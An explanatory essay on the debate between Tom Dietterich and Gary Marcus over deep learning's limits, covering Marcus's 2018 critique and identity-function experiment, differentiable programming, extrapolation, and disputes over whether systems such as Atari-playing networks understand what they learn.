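# Tom Dietterich and Gary Marcus on deep learning and its limits

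## Marcus's case against deep learning in January 2018

Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers by adjusting the strength of their connections to reduce their errors. It took off in artificial intelligence after 2012, when such a network beat earlier systems at naming the objects in photographs. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, have disagreed about it in public since January 2018. They disagree about what the term covers, what it would take for a machine to understand anything, and how to fix unreliable systems. They also agree on a lot. Both think people overhype the field, and neither would simply trust what its systems produce.

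Dietterich, born in 1954, received his doctorate from Stanford in 1984 and spent his career at Oregon State University. His faculty page there, *Thomas G. Dietterich*, lists him as one of the founders of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve from data. One of his contributions, error-correcting output coding, turns a choice among many categories into a series of yes-or-no questions, with enough redundancy that a few wrong answers don't change the result. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence from 2014 to 2016. He also worked on how AI systems fail. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, describes one of his projects, for which a $200,000 grant was recommended, on making AI robust and transparent by detecting and explaining anomalies.

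Marcus, born in 1970, came to AI from the study of how children learn language. As a doctoral student under Steven Pinker at MIT, he studied why children say words like "breaked" and "goed", which look like a rule applied too widely. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) argued that a theory of the mind needs symbols as well as networks. He became a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and has also built companies. MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus* lists him as founder of Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning firm that Uber bought in 2016.

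### Networks and symbols

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Input units represent things like pixels or words, output units represent answers, and hidden units sit in between. Each connection between units has a weight. A unit multiplies the activity arriving on each connection by that connection's weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a function that sets its own activity.

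Training usually starts from random weights. The network takes an example and produces an answer, and the program measures how far that answer is from the right one. A procedure called backpropagation then works back through the layers and calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, the network has learned a mapping, a rule that takes each input to an output, such as a picture of a handwritten 7 to the label "7".

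Symbolic AI, also called GOFAI for "good old-fashioned AI", applies explicit rules to symbols and variables. The equation *f = ma* gives a force for any mass and acceleration, including pairs nobody has tried, because the rule is defined over the variables *m* and *a* rather than past cases. Ordinary computer programs also apply explicit rules to variables.

### The definition and the core argument

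Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which appeared on January 2, 2018, set out ten challenges for deep learning and proposed a remedy. Dietterich objected to it on Twitter a day later, according to Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018).

Marcus described deep learning as "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns", based on sample data and using networks with multiple layers. He limited this definition to deep learning "as it is primarily used". A footnote lists other uses, such as compressing images and generating synthetic ones, which he called less popular and left outside the article's scope. He also noted that networks form their own intermediate representations, such as units that respond to horizontal lines. The dispute that followed was partly about how much these qualifications mattered.

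In the paper, Marcus credits deep learning with considerable progress in speech recognition, image recognition and game playing. He finds no flaw in its mathematics and says that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for anything else. But data are finite, so a system has to generalize from the examples it has. It can interpolate, filling in between known examples, or extrapolate, giving correct answers outside the range they cover. Marcus claims that deep learning interpolates well when it has plenty of data and the test cases resemble the training cases, but that it extrapolates badly. Most of his ten challenges are versions of this problem.

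### The ten challenges

Marcus argued that deep learning needed far more data than people do to learn an abstraction. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can work out whether they have any schmisters, and whether their best friend does, from that one definition and perhaps one example. Deep learning in 2018, Marcus wrote, had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition. The network behind the 2012 breakthrough had 60 million parameters and trained on roughly a million distinct images.

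Marcus also discussed transfer, meaning how well a skill carries over when the task changes. He pointed out that the word "deep" refers to the number of layers in a network, not to depth of understanding. He cited Atari-playing programs that broke down when researchers made small changes to a game, and an experiment with reading.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested sixteen published models on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They altered each question's key words, made up a false answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers fixed the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. Jia and Liang then added the surviving sentence to the end of the paragraph. For a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model correctly answered John Elway. It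 changed its answer to Jeff Dean after they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

Across the sixteen models, the mean F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer, fell from 75% to 36%. This was a harsh test, because the procedure tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the one that lowered its score most. With a single sentence chosen at random, the models still averaged only about 47%, while human readers fell from 92.6% to 89.2%. The effect is real and large, though a bit less specific to deep learning than Marcus made it sound. He described the models as neural networks, but one of the sixteen was a logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, and its score also fell by more than half.

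A third group of challenges concerns structure and inference. Sentences can contain other clauses, such as "who previously crossed the Atlantic" in a sentence about a teenager's flying record. Most deep learning models of the time treated a sentence as a sequence of words, and Marcus argued that they had no direct way to represent this nesting. He cited Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who found in 2017 that recurrent networks, then common for language, failed badly when a test required them to combine familiar parts systematically. A system that cannot tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" will also draw the wrong conclusions about who is leaving whom. There was also no straightforward way to build people's existing knowledge into a network. One group had trained a network to predict from pixels how towers of blocks fall, without giving it any of Newton's physics.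 Common-sense reasoning seemed even further off. People can easily answer "Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt?" without having trained on anything like it, and Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried such questions with deep learning. This point is weaker than it looks, because questions nobody has tried may or may not be hard for deep learning.

Marcus's example on causation is height and vocabulary, which rise together because children grow. A network can easily learn the correlation, but it has no built-in representation of why it holds. A related worry is that the world changes. For example, Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu from search queries, did very well at first but missed the peak of the 2013 season.

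Marcus's remaining arguments concern trust and engineering. A network's developers can point to node *i* in layer *j* but usually can't explain what it contributes, which is awkward in medicine or finance. Marcus conceded that this opacity might not matter if the systems were robust enough, but they weren't. Researchers had got networks to mistake lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Engineers can assemble an aircraft engine from parts with known guarantees, but machine learning offers nothing comparable, as the researcher Léon Bottou had observed in 2015. A team at Google had called machine learning "the high-interest credit card of technical debt", meaning that it is easy to get something working in a limited setting but problems follow later.

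Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", so Marcus was mostly describing the state of the art at the start of 2018. He cited an experiment he had run in 1997 as a reason to expect the problems to last.

### The identity experiment

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) reported training a neural network on a very simple task, the identity function *f(x) = x*, where the output is a copy of the input. The network had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, and each input and output unit stood for one binary digit. It learned the task when he trained it on all 1,024 possible patterns, but when he trained it only on even numbers, it failed on odd ones. For example, given ten ones, it returned nine ones and a zero.

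Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, gives a four-digit version that fits in a small table.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 | 0000 |
| Test, typical human answer | 1111 | 1111 |
| Test, typical network answer | 1111 | 1110 |

In decimal, the network's answer is *f*(15) = 14.

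The reason lies in the formula that backpropagation uses to change a weight. For a connection into an output unit it is:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the sending unit

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

Even numbers in binary end in 0. The input unit for the ones digit was therefore at 0 in every training example, and anything multiplied by 0 is 0. The connections leading out of that unit never changed from their random starting values. (They run to hidden units, where the error signal takes a longer form, but the sending unit's activity still multiplies the whole thing.)

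The output unit for the ones digit had a target of 0 in every training example. Suppose its output starts at 0.6. Its error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144, which is negative, so training lowers the weights into it from active units. This continues until the unit stays near 0 whatever the input. When the network is then given 15, the ones-digit input switches on for the first time, but training never changed the connections from that input, and it has pushed the matching output toward 0.

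Even if the network learns to copy three of the digits perfectly, that doesn't help it copy the fourth, because the formula for one output unit contains no term for any other output unit. The output units share the hidden layer, but the network must still learn each unit's connections from that layer separately. Marcus tried more hidden units and more hidden layers, and neither made a difference.

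Every example the network trained on ended in 0, so its answer wasn't a mathematical mistake, and Marcus called it "a perfectly reasonable induction". He argued that people generalize differently, and from very little. He and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of made-up sentences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", then tested them on new syllables. The infants paid attention longer to "wo fe fe", which breaks the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which keeps it.

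To answer the objection that the test was unfair because the network had not been trained on any number ending in 1, Marcus built a network that could either copy a number or invert it, depending on an extra input. Inverting a number turned each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained the network to invert all sixteen four-digit numbers, so that the last digit took both values, and then to copy only the even ones. It still couldn't copy 1111.

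A harder objection is that some networks do solve the problem. If a single unit represents the whole number by its level of activity, one connection with a weight of 1 will copy any number. Marcus replied that such a network is really a symbolic variable built out of network parts. This reply has an obvious risk of circularity, since any network that succeeds could be called symbolic. He denied that it was circular, saying that the networks he criticized could *represent* the identity function with the right weights but could not *learn* it from the even numbers.

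It is unclear how far these arguments apply to the networks of 2018. The 1997 networks were tiny and lacked convolution, a design that reuses the same weights at every position in an image, so that whatever the network learns about a circle in one corner holds in the others. The identity network lacked this kind of sharing, and Marcus accepted that it solves the problem for objects that move around in an image. The mathematical argument covers networks that train each connection independently and then meet a feature that was absent from training. It probably doesn't explain Jia and Liang's result, since their distracting sentences consist mostly of ordinary words. Marcus relied on a resemblance between the failures of small and large networks to extend his argument from one to the other. The resemblance is suggestive and a good reason to test systems outside their training data, but it doesn't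 prove that the larger networks must fail for the same reason.

### The proposed remedy

Marcus did not want to abandon deep learning, which he called "a power screwdriver in a world in which we also need hammers". His suggestions for finding other tools included unsupervised learning, which does without human labels. He thought its usual forms, such as predicting the next frame of a video, would still leave systems needing a lot of data and lacking explicit variables. He was more interested in how children set themselves problems, like climbing through the gap in the back of a chair. He also suggested drawing on cognitive and developmental psychology and setting harder tests, such as building a program that could watch any video and answer open-ended questions about it, or a robot that could put up IKEA shelves from the instructions.

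Marcus's suggestion most closely tied to the identity experiment was to build hybrid systems that join neural networks to symbolic components. He admitted that symbolic systems had often proved brittle by themselves, though their builders had far less data and computing power. In a hybrid, deep learning would handle perception and the symbolic part would handle inference and abstraction, much as the brain seems to combine sensory areas with regions that work more abstractly. A rule like "copy *x*" applies to odd and even numbers alike, so a system with such rules would not need to be trained on every case.

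Marcus could point to early attempts at the alternative he proposed, including the differentiable neural computer, a network joined to an external memory, but he acknowledged that none had yet scaled up to anything like general intelligence. In January 2018 his alternative was still a research program, while deep learning already worked commercially. He most feared that the field would never seriously try the alternative. Borrowing a term from network training, he said AI might get stuck in a "local minimum", a place where every small step makes things worse even though a much better solution exists further away.

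## Dietterich's reply and the straw man charge

Dietterich answered Marcus's paper with a Twitter thread of at least ten posts, by Synced's count. The Next Web's *That's not how any of this works* (2018) reproduces the first post, dated January 4, 2018, in full. In it Dietterich called the paper disappointing and said that Marcus "barely addresses the accomplishments of deep learning", such as translation, and minimized others, such as ImageNet, the photo collection behind the 2012 breakthrough. Marcus had called ImageNet's world "very finite", and Dietterich asked whether the thousand categories in its standard contest were supposed to be a small number.

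Synced also quoted Dietterich's comment in the thread that deep learning "learns representations as well as mappings", meaning that a network forms its own internal encoding of the input on the way to an answer. He also called deep learning a new style of programming. *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) paraphrases another post, probably from the same thread, in which Dietterich said that no method extrapolates at all.

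Dietterich in effect accused Marcus of attacking a straw man, a weaker version of deep learning than the one researchers were building. The phrase "straw man" is a summary of his objection and doesn't appear in any of the surviving posts.

Dietterich's main example was translation. A typical translation network of the time turned each word of the source sentence into a list of numbers, then ran the lists through a recurrent network that combined each word with the words around it. A second network used the stored results to produce the translation one word at a time. Training, rather than the designers, determined what the stored numbers represented, because numbers that kept the useful information led to better translations. Dietterich said this worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. He was right, but statistical systems had overtaken the rule-based ones before neural networks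 arrived, so by 2018 this was an easy standard to meet.

### Deep learning as a style of programming

Dietterich called the new style differentiable programming. A programmer writes the outline of a program and leaves some of the numbers blank. The program starts with random numbers in the blanks, runs on an example, and gets a score for its error. Its operations respond smoothly to small changes, so backpropagation and gradient descent can adjust those numbers just as they adjust a network's weights. The outline can include loops and conditions, so the same program can take more steps for a long sentence than for a short one.

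Dietterich said the field was still working out the reusable constructs of this style and listed some it already had, beginning with convolution. In ordinary programming, someone who needs the same calculation in many places writes it once, as a function, and calls it each time. Convolution is a function in this sense because it reuses one small set of weights at every position in an image.

Another item on the list was the LSTM, short for long short-term memory, a unit that stores a number and updates it at each step:

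new memory = keep × old memory + write × new value

The unit also learns how to set *keep* and *write*, which lie between 0 and 1. If *keep* is 1 and *write* is 0, the stored number stays the same. If *keep* is 0.9, *write* is 0.1, the old memory is 0.8 and the new value is 0.5, the result is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. Gradient descent can adjust these settings in small steps, such as from 0.9 to 0.91. An ordinary program either overwrites a variable or leaves it alone, and a hard switch like that gives backpropagation no useful gradient.

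The idea predated the thread. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), Olah compared network designs to functional programming in 2015, and Dalrymple titled a 2016 essay *Differentiable Programming*. In that essay, published by Edge, Dalrymple credited the success of deep learning to backpropagation and to "weight-tying", the reuse of one component in many places. Dalrymple imagined a language in which the programmer would sketch a program's structure and leave the details to the optimizer.

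Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research and a pioneer of convolution, took Dietterich's side. "Tom is exactly right," he wrote, according to Synced. LeCun, who had debated Marcus at New York University the previous October, suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which relies on labeled examples. He also said Marcus had made "exactly zero" valuable recommendations.

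On January 5, in a Facebook post titled *Differentiable Programming*, LeCun (2018) declared deep learning dead as a buzz-phrase and hailed its successor with "Vive Differentiable Programming!" He admitted that the new name was "little more than a rebranding", but he cared that people were building software out of trainable blocks. He added that this would not be enough for "true" AI, which would need other concepts, including a kind of predictive learning. LeCun therefore agreed with the paper he had just dismissed that deep learning was not enough, though he and Marcus disagreed about what to add.

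### The charge against the text

The paper contradicts some of these criticisms. Marcus did not confuse deep learning with supervised learning. He wrote that deep learning and unsupervised learning "are not in logical opposition", and that deep learning had mostly used labeled data but didn't have to. He also credited networks with forming their own representations. Dietterich could fairly say that Marcus gave this too little weight, but not that he overlooked it.

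Marcus also limited his definition to deep learning "as it is primarily used", and his footnote to it covers several of the things Dietterich listed. Dietterich named GANs (generative adversarial networks), which learn to produce synthetic images, and VAEs (variational autoencoders), which learn to compress data and generate more like it. The footnote mentions both kinds of use, along with variational inference, the approximation method that gives VAEs their name, so Marcus hadn't overlooked them.

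The phrase "very finite" is also milder in context. Marcus was saying that every picture in ImageNet belongs to one of a fixed set of a thousand categories. He later contrasted this with language, which has no limit on possible sentences, and a thousand is small by that standard. Still, the phrase is a grudging description of the result that revived the field.

The complaint about translation holds up better. Marcus mentions translation only in lists of successes and never discusses how it works. This is a serious gap, because translation doesn't fit his account of what deep learning is good for. He says that deep learning excels at "closed-end classification problems" and that using it for open-ended language understanding is like forcing a square peg into a round hole. Yet a translation network takes in and produces sentences nobody has written before. Marcus needed to address this, and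 could have replied that translating doesn't require understanding or that the systems break on unusual sentences.

Marcus's conclusion is also broader than his definition, which set generative uses aside. He concluded that deep learning as a whole had no general solution to generalizing outside the training examples. That may well have been true in January 2018, but a paper that excludes generative models can't do much to show it.

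Marcus described the most common use of deep learning and labeled it as such, so the straw man charge is mostly wrong about his definition. It is partly right about his argument, because he then drew conclusions about the rest of deep learning.

A plainer straw man appeared in The Next Web, which reported that Marcus wanted researchers to abandon deep learning and start over. Marcus wrote explicitly in his paper that they needn't abandon it, and he later protested in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* that he doesn't hate it. But the same article reproduces a September 2017 post in which he wrote, "Deep Learning is not enough, and we need to start over". Readers who remembered that post had some reason to expect him to reject deep learning.

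### One function for every digit

What counts as deep learning also affects how to score Marcus's own experiment, in which networks that had learned to copy even binary numbers failed on odd ones. As an illustration, suppose a network applies the same tiny function to each of four digits: output = *w* × input. There is only one weight, so the errors on all four digits go into the same adjustment:

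change in *w* = learning rate × sum over the digits of (target − output) × input

If *w* starts at 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.1, the network can be trained on 14, which is 1110 in binary. Each of the three 1s produces an output of 0.6 where the target is 1, an error of 0.4. The last digit is 0 and contributes nothing. The errors add up to 1.2, which is multiplied by the learning rate, so *w* rises by 0.12 to 0.72. A second round raises *w* to 0.804, and further rounds bring it closer to 1.

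When the network then receives 15, the last digit is 1 for the first time. The function that handles it has already learned from the other three digits to copy its input, so the network outputs 1111. In Marcus's network, the last digit had its own connections, which training on even numbers never changed.

Mitchell and colleagues ran this kind of test on the numbers from 0 to 31, each written as five binary digits. Every network in the table learned the even numbers almost perfectly.

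| Network | Squared error on odd numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for each digit | 0.99 |
| Same function at every digit (convolution) | 0.000032 |
| Digits recoded, with 1 as 0 and 0 as 1 | 0.000010 |
| Weights constrained so that no input gets lost | 0.000041 |
| Digits converted into a single number | 0.000008 |

Recoding works because the last digit of an even number is then input as a 1, so its weight gets trained. Mitchell and colleagues called this "a cheap hack" because it would fail if the training numbers had more than one fixed digit. They thought the single-number version was the practical choice but said it "cheats" by avoiding the difficulty. That version closely resembles the one-unit network that Marcus had already dismissed as a symbolic variable built from network parts. Convolution comes closest to what a person would do, which is to notice that each output position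 matches an input position and do the same thing at every one.

By Dietterich's definition, that is clearly a success for deep learning, since convolution is the first construct on his list. But Marcus had named convolution as one of the few cases in which researchers built prior knowledge into a network, and he was asking for more of that. The even numbers fit "copy every digit" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0" equally well, so they could not determine which rule the network should follow. Training found the value of *w*, but the network gets 15 right because a person decided that all the digits should share it.

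Marcus had also anticipated the reply that convolution solves his problem. He said it solves "one particular class" of such problems, those where something stays the same when it moves, and he cited Lake and Baroni's language experiments as evidence that the solution wasn't general. Sharing a function across positions helps only if somebody knows which positions to treat alike. That's easy for copying digits, but in "John loves Mary", swapping the names changes who loves whom.

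Language does have symmetries that a designer can build in. If one sentence contradicts another, then the second also contradicts the first. Mitchell and colleagues tested a network trained to judge pairs of sentences on contradictions, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 78% when they reversed the order of each pair. They built another version that applied the same function to both orders and added the results before deciding. It scored 86% on the original order and 85% on the reversed one. The ordinary network had plenty of examples but only partly learned a rule that people find obvious. The fix was a small change to the neural network and didn't require a separate symbolic reasoner.

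Both men wanted the field to find more constructs of this kind. Marcus recommended putting "microprocessor-like operations" into neural networks. His examples of progress toward hybrids included the differentiable neural computer, which has an external memory, and programs with differentiable interpreters. Dietterich's list also includes memory units. He can therefore count a differentiable neural computer as deep learning, while Marcus can count it as a first step beyond deep learning. They could not settle this difference by experimenting on the machine.

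Later writers have not settled the boundary either. Stanford CS221's *Differentiable programming*, a set of course notes, calls the subject closely related to deep learning and prefers the newer term as more precise. *Differentiable programming* (2022) describes it as a programming model that generalizes deep learning and lets the programmer build in what is already known about a problem. *What Is Differentiable Programming?* (2019), from the makers of the machine learning library Flux, gives the example of a 3D renderer, the software that turns a description of a scene into pixels. A programmer can put the renderer inside a trainable system, which then doesn't have to learn from data the knowledge the renderer already contains. Flux's makers call such combinations "hybrid models", which was Marcus's term for what he wanted.

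Apart from the dispute over names, one technical difference remains. Marcus's hybrids could include strict symbolic rules, whereas differentiable programming needs gradients. Many symbolic rules either apply or don't. For example, a person either is or isn't a sister over 10 and under 21. A programmer can soften such a rule, as the LSTM softens the decision to overwrite a variable, but the softened rule may give answers that the strict one would forbid.

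### Whether anything extrapolates

Dietterich disagrees with Marcus most strongly in the paraphrased post. Marcus had said that deep learning interpolates between known examples but can't reliably extrapolate beyond them. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Dietterich replied that a system which seems to extrapolate is really interpolating, because it represents the new cases in a way that makes them resemble the old ones.

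They objected that science is full of real extrapolation. In 1705, for example, Edmond Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet whose orbit took twice as long as any Newton had known. Dietterich could answer that Newton's law is the sort of representation he meant, because it makes a comet and a planet look alike. But that answer would make his claim a little too hard to disprove, since anyone can redescribe a successful extrapolation afterward as interpolation in the right representation, just as Marcus could describe any successful network as secretly symbolic.

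*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes two ways to distinguish interpolation from extrapolation. In the first, a system interpolates only when a new case falls inside the convex hull of its training data, the region containing all possible weighted averages of the training examples. Images have so many pixels that a new photograph almost never falls inside this region, so Balestriero and colleagues argue that nearly all practical predictions of this kind are extrapolations. In the second, realistic images lie on a curved surface within the space of all possible images, and a network learns to flatten that surface and interpolate along it. This second account is close to what Dietterich said in 2018, but the 2026 paper also concludes that networks probably extrapolate poorly beyond the surface, which is close to what Marcus said.

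Marcus's odd numbers count as extrapolation in both senses. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so blending them digit by digit never produces a number that ends in 1, and the odd numbers lie outside the space that the even ones occupy.

Dietterich's point is most useful as a question about whether networks can learn the right representation on their own. Sometimes they can, as with word2vec, a 2013 system that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it. If you take the numbers for "king", subtract those for "man" and add those for "woman", the result is close to the numbers for "queen", although nobody trained the system on analogies. Mitchell and colleagues found that the standard version solved 50% to 53% of a set of analogies. When they replaced a simple sum in its training objective with a more flexible function, the score fell to 43% for the smallest model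 and 32% for the largest. So although word2vec learned its representation, how useful that representation was for analogies depended on a choice its designers had made about the objective.

Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, deliberately changed the representation. They built visual analogy problems at increasing distances from the training data and added a step that rescales a network's encoding of each object relative to the other objects in the same problem. This pushed the network to encode relations, such as one object being larger than another, and it extrapolated considerably better than several competing techniques. The result fits Dietterich's view that extrapolation depends on the representation. It also partly supports Marcus, since the researchers had to add the rescaling step themselves.

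## The dispute over hype and the word "understand"

In November 2018 Marcus got into a bigger argument on Twitter, mainly with LeCun, over whether deep learning could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with human-level intelligence. By Marcus's account in Nautilus, it started when he shared an interview with Yoshua Bengio, another deep learning pioneer, who wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning and learning about causes. Marcus agreed with almost every word and thought he had been making the same point since 2012. According to Marcus, LeCun replied that Marcus hated deep learning and had no right to criticize it because he didn't develop algorithms.

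Their positions were closer than this suggests. In a November 26 post reproduced by The Next Web, LeCun wrote that deep learning exists and AGI doesn't, so something must be missing, and "the interesting question is precisely what". He claimed only that deep learning "will be part of the solution". Marcus had just promised to eat his hat if anyone showed him a deep network that could invent mathematics, but he also wanted deep learning to be part of the solution. He thought the missing piece was symbol manipulation.

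LeCun's post defined deep learning as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", so he and Marcus could again call the same program different things. One of Marcus's examples involved Fizz-Buzz, a counting game in which players say "fizz" for multiples of 3 and "buzz" for multiples of 5. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, found that a standard multilayer network couldn't learn the game's rules. They did far better with a hybrid that combined backpropagation with explicit variables and smoothed versions of symbolic operations. Marcus called this "gradient descent plus symbols, not gradient descent alone".

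Dietterich played a small part in the dispute. The Next Web quotes him once, as saying he didn't think StarCraft counted as "operational code for Facebook". The remark comes from a side argument about how much Facebook's StarCraft-playing program relied on rules, and it has no bearing on AGI.

Marcus did answer another of Dietterich's posts from that month, about the scope of deep learning. He called Dietterich "technically correct", since nobody had formally proved what deep learning can't do and the field was still evolving. But he said Dietterich was neglecting a lot of "strong suggestive evidence" of limits, such as poor reasoning and poor language comprehension. He added a new example of image-recognition networks misclassifying an overturned school bus as a snowplow.

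Marcus was right that good evidence doesn't have to be a proof. Anyone deciding whether to put a 2018 network in a car should care a great deal about the school bus example. It is weaker evidence about deep learning in general, because the next network might have a different design. If deep learning includes everything trained by gradients, then no list of failures could show that the whole approach is limited, which also makes "no known limits" a fairly weak recommendation.

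### Learning and "genuine" knowledge

On December 18, 2018, Dietterich posted a Twitter thread about a column by Kalev Leetaru. Leetaru's summary of the column, the GDELT Project's *Does AI Truly Learn*, describes deep learning as "nothing more than a pile of software code and statistics". He thought that people who describe such systems as learning and thinking forget the systems' limits, and that this is dangerous when the systems are used in medicine or driverless cars.

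Dietterich replied with a definition from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who said that a system learns when it changes in a way that improves its performance. By this definition, a spam filter that catches 70 of every 100 junk messages before training and 95 afterward has learned, even though it consists of code and statistics. Simon was also a founder of symbolic AI, and Marcus places his own book in the tradition of Simon and Allen Newell, so Dietterich was not taking his definition from an advocate of deep learning.

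Simon's definition is easy to meet, and meeting it doesn't show what a system knows. To judge that, Dietterich proposed asking how useful it is to model the system as having knowledge, instead of asking whether the knowledge is "genuine". For example, it's useful to say that a navigation app knows a bridge is closed, because you can then predict that it will send you another way. It would be less useful to assume that the app knows why the bridge closed or whether the ferry will be crowded. So the answer is a matter of degree and depends on what you are trying to predict.

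Dietterich also shared many of Leetaru's worries. He agreed that people should fight the hype and that high-risk uses of AI were a concern, and he didn't think human-level AI was close. But he thought people could accept all of this and still say that the systems learn.

### What the Breakout system learned

Marcus had argued in his January 2018 paper that words like these do real harm. His main example was Breakout, an Atari game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Good players tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, breaking lots of bricks. In 2015 DeepMind presented a system that learned Atari games by reinforcement learning, adjusting its network to get more reward, without knowing the rules in advance. According to a widely shared video, after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes"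 that tunneling works best.

Marcus wrote that the system "has learned no such thing". He thought it had learned responses to particular situations and had no concept of a tunnel or a wall. He called the video's wording an overattribution, a term from animal psychology for crediting an animal with more than its behavior shows.

His evidence came from *Schema Networks* (2017), a paper by researchers at the company Vicarious. They trained a network on ordinary Breakout using A3C, a successor to DeepMind's 2015 method, and then changed the game without training the network further. The table gives the average scores. The second column is for a version of A3C that also received labels for the shapes on the screen and the parts of the paddle. The last column is for Vicarious's system, which learns rules about cause and effect.

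| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and labels | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Bricks that reappear in random places | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

A3C scored almost nothing when the paddle was moved up a few pixels, a change that would barely bother a person. The comparison has some problems, though. Vicarious gave no score for A3C on the ordinary game, so the table doesn't show how far its score fell. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports both kinds of score for a different A3C network, which scored over 400 on Breakout and at most 3 on altered versions. Vicarious also used a separate vision system to pick out the objects for Schema Networks.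 Marcus noted that Vicarious's method apparently couldn't play the range of games that DeepMind's could.

The system in the video was also different from the one that failed. Marcus said so in his paper, and cited other researchers who had fooled both kinds of system with deliberately misleading inputs. It's reasonable to suspect that the 2015 system would have failed Vicarious's tests too, but these results don't show it directly.

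In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) studied a strong Breakout player by blurring parts of the screen and measuring how much the network's output changed. They found that the network entered a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. Once a tunneling spot started to affect the output, it kept doing so until the tunnel was finished. Anyone watching this player would predict its next shots better by assuming it was aiming for a tunnel.

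Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested that interpretation on another Breakout-playing network by moving the tunnel. If the network had learned to look for tunnels in general, it should have responded about equally to a tunnel anywhere in the wall. Instead, its response weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. They measured what the network responded to rather than where it sent the ball, but the result makes a general concept of a tunnel look unlikely. They also collected 46 claims about game-playing networks based on the same sort of evidence as that interpretation, and found that researchers had backed up only three with further experiments.

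On the altered games, A3C fails both Dietterich's standard and Marcus's. If you assumed A3C knew that the paddle sends the ball back, you would expect it to cope with a slightly higher paddle, and you would be badly wrong. Dietterich's test is whether such an assumption is useful, and here it isn't. Marcus would say A3C never had the concept at all.

Dietterich and Marcus disagree about the unmodified game. By Dietterich's standard, it is useful to say that a strong player knows tunneling works, as long as the layout stays the same. Marcus rejects even this limited claim, because he thinks a real concept of a wall would have to survive small changes. Dietterich would treat the failures as showing the limits of the system's knowledge, while Marcus takes them as evidence that it had only a superficial substitute for knowledge.

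Dietterich's standard can be too generous if people apply it only to the ordinary game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the table-tennis game Pong, in which the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down. Networks trained on Pong learn to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, so they do worse when researchers hide the opponent or change how it moves. The description "it watches the ball" would have predicted their behavior very well in ordinary play. People can find out that it's wrong only by changing the game, as Marcus wanted them to do.

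Marcus's standard doesn't account well for degrees of understanding. Blüml and colleagues tested networks on modified versions of 17 Atari games. Each network had trained on a single game, and the changes mostly made the games easier. They also tested 128 people, each on one game and one variation of it, and the people adapted far better. Every type of AI player got worse overall, but by different amounts. One type that represents the screen as objects lost about 20% of its score, and another still beat expert humans on average. Some types coped with the changes so much better than others that it would be strange to say they all simply lack the relevant concepts.

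I think the case comes out slightly in Marcus's favor on the word "realizes".

 

A person who realizes that tunneling works can still do it after someone raises the paddle, so readers of the video's caption would expect the same of the system. Dietterich's question is better for describing what the system can do, because it allows for partial success and people answering it have to say where that success ends.

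### The 2019 debate on understanding

The argument about the word "understand" resumed in 2019. In August, Marcus argued in Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019) that machines without common sense would never comprehend a passage of fiction or find their way around a cluttered home to tidy it before guests arrive. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were about to publish *Rebooting AI*, a book about where deep learning falls short.

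By the autumn many researchers were arguing on Twitter about what machine understanding is. TWIML's *What Does it Mean for a Machine to “Understand”?* (2019), the page for a podcast interview with Dietterich on November 7, names Marcus among those who had taken part. Dietterich had contributed a blog post of the same title. TWIML reports that he counted even very narrow examples as understanding, but doesn't say what he thought of Marcus's view.

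Jack Clark, who worked on policy at the AI company OpenAI, quoted the post in his newsletter, *Import AI 171*. According to Clark (2019), Dietterich wanted researchers to make progress "without engaging in debates about what counts as “genuine” understanding" and to decide which capabilities to aim for over the next 5, 10 or 50 years. He also asked them to stop dismissing their successes as "fake".

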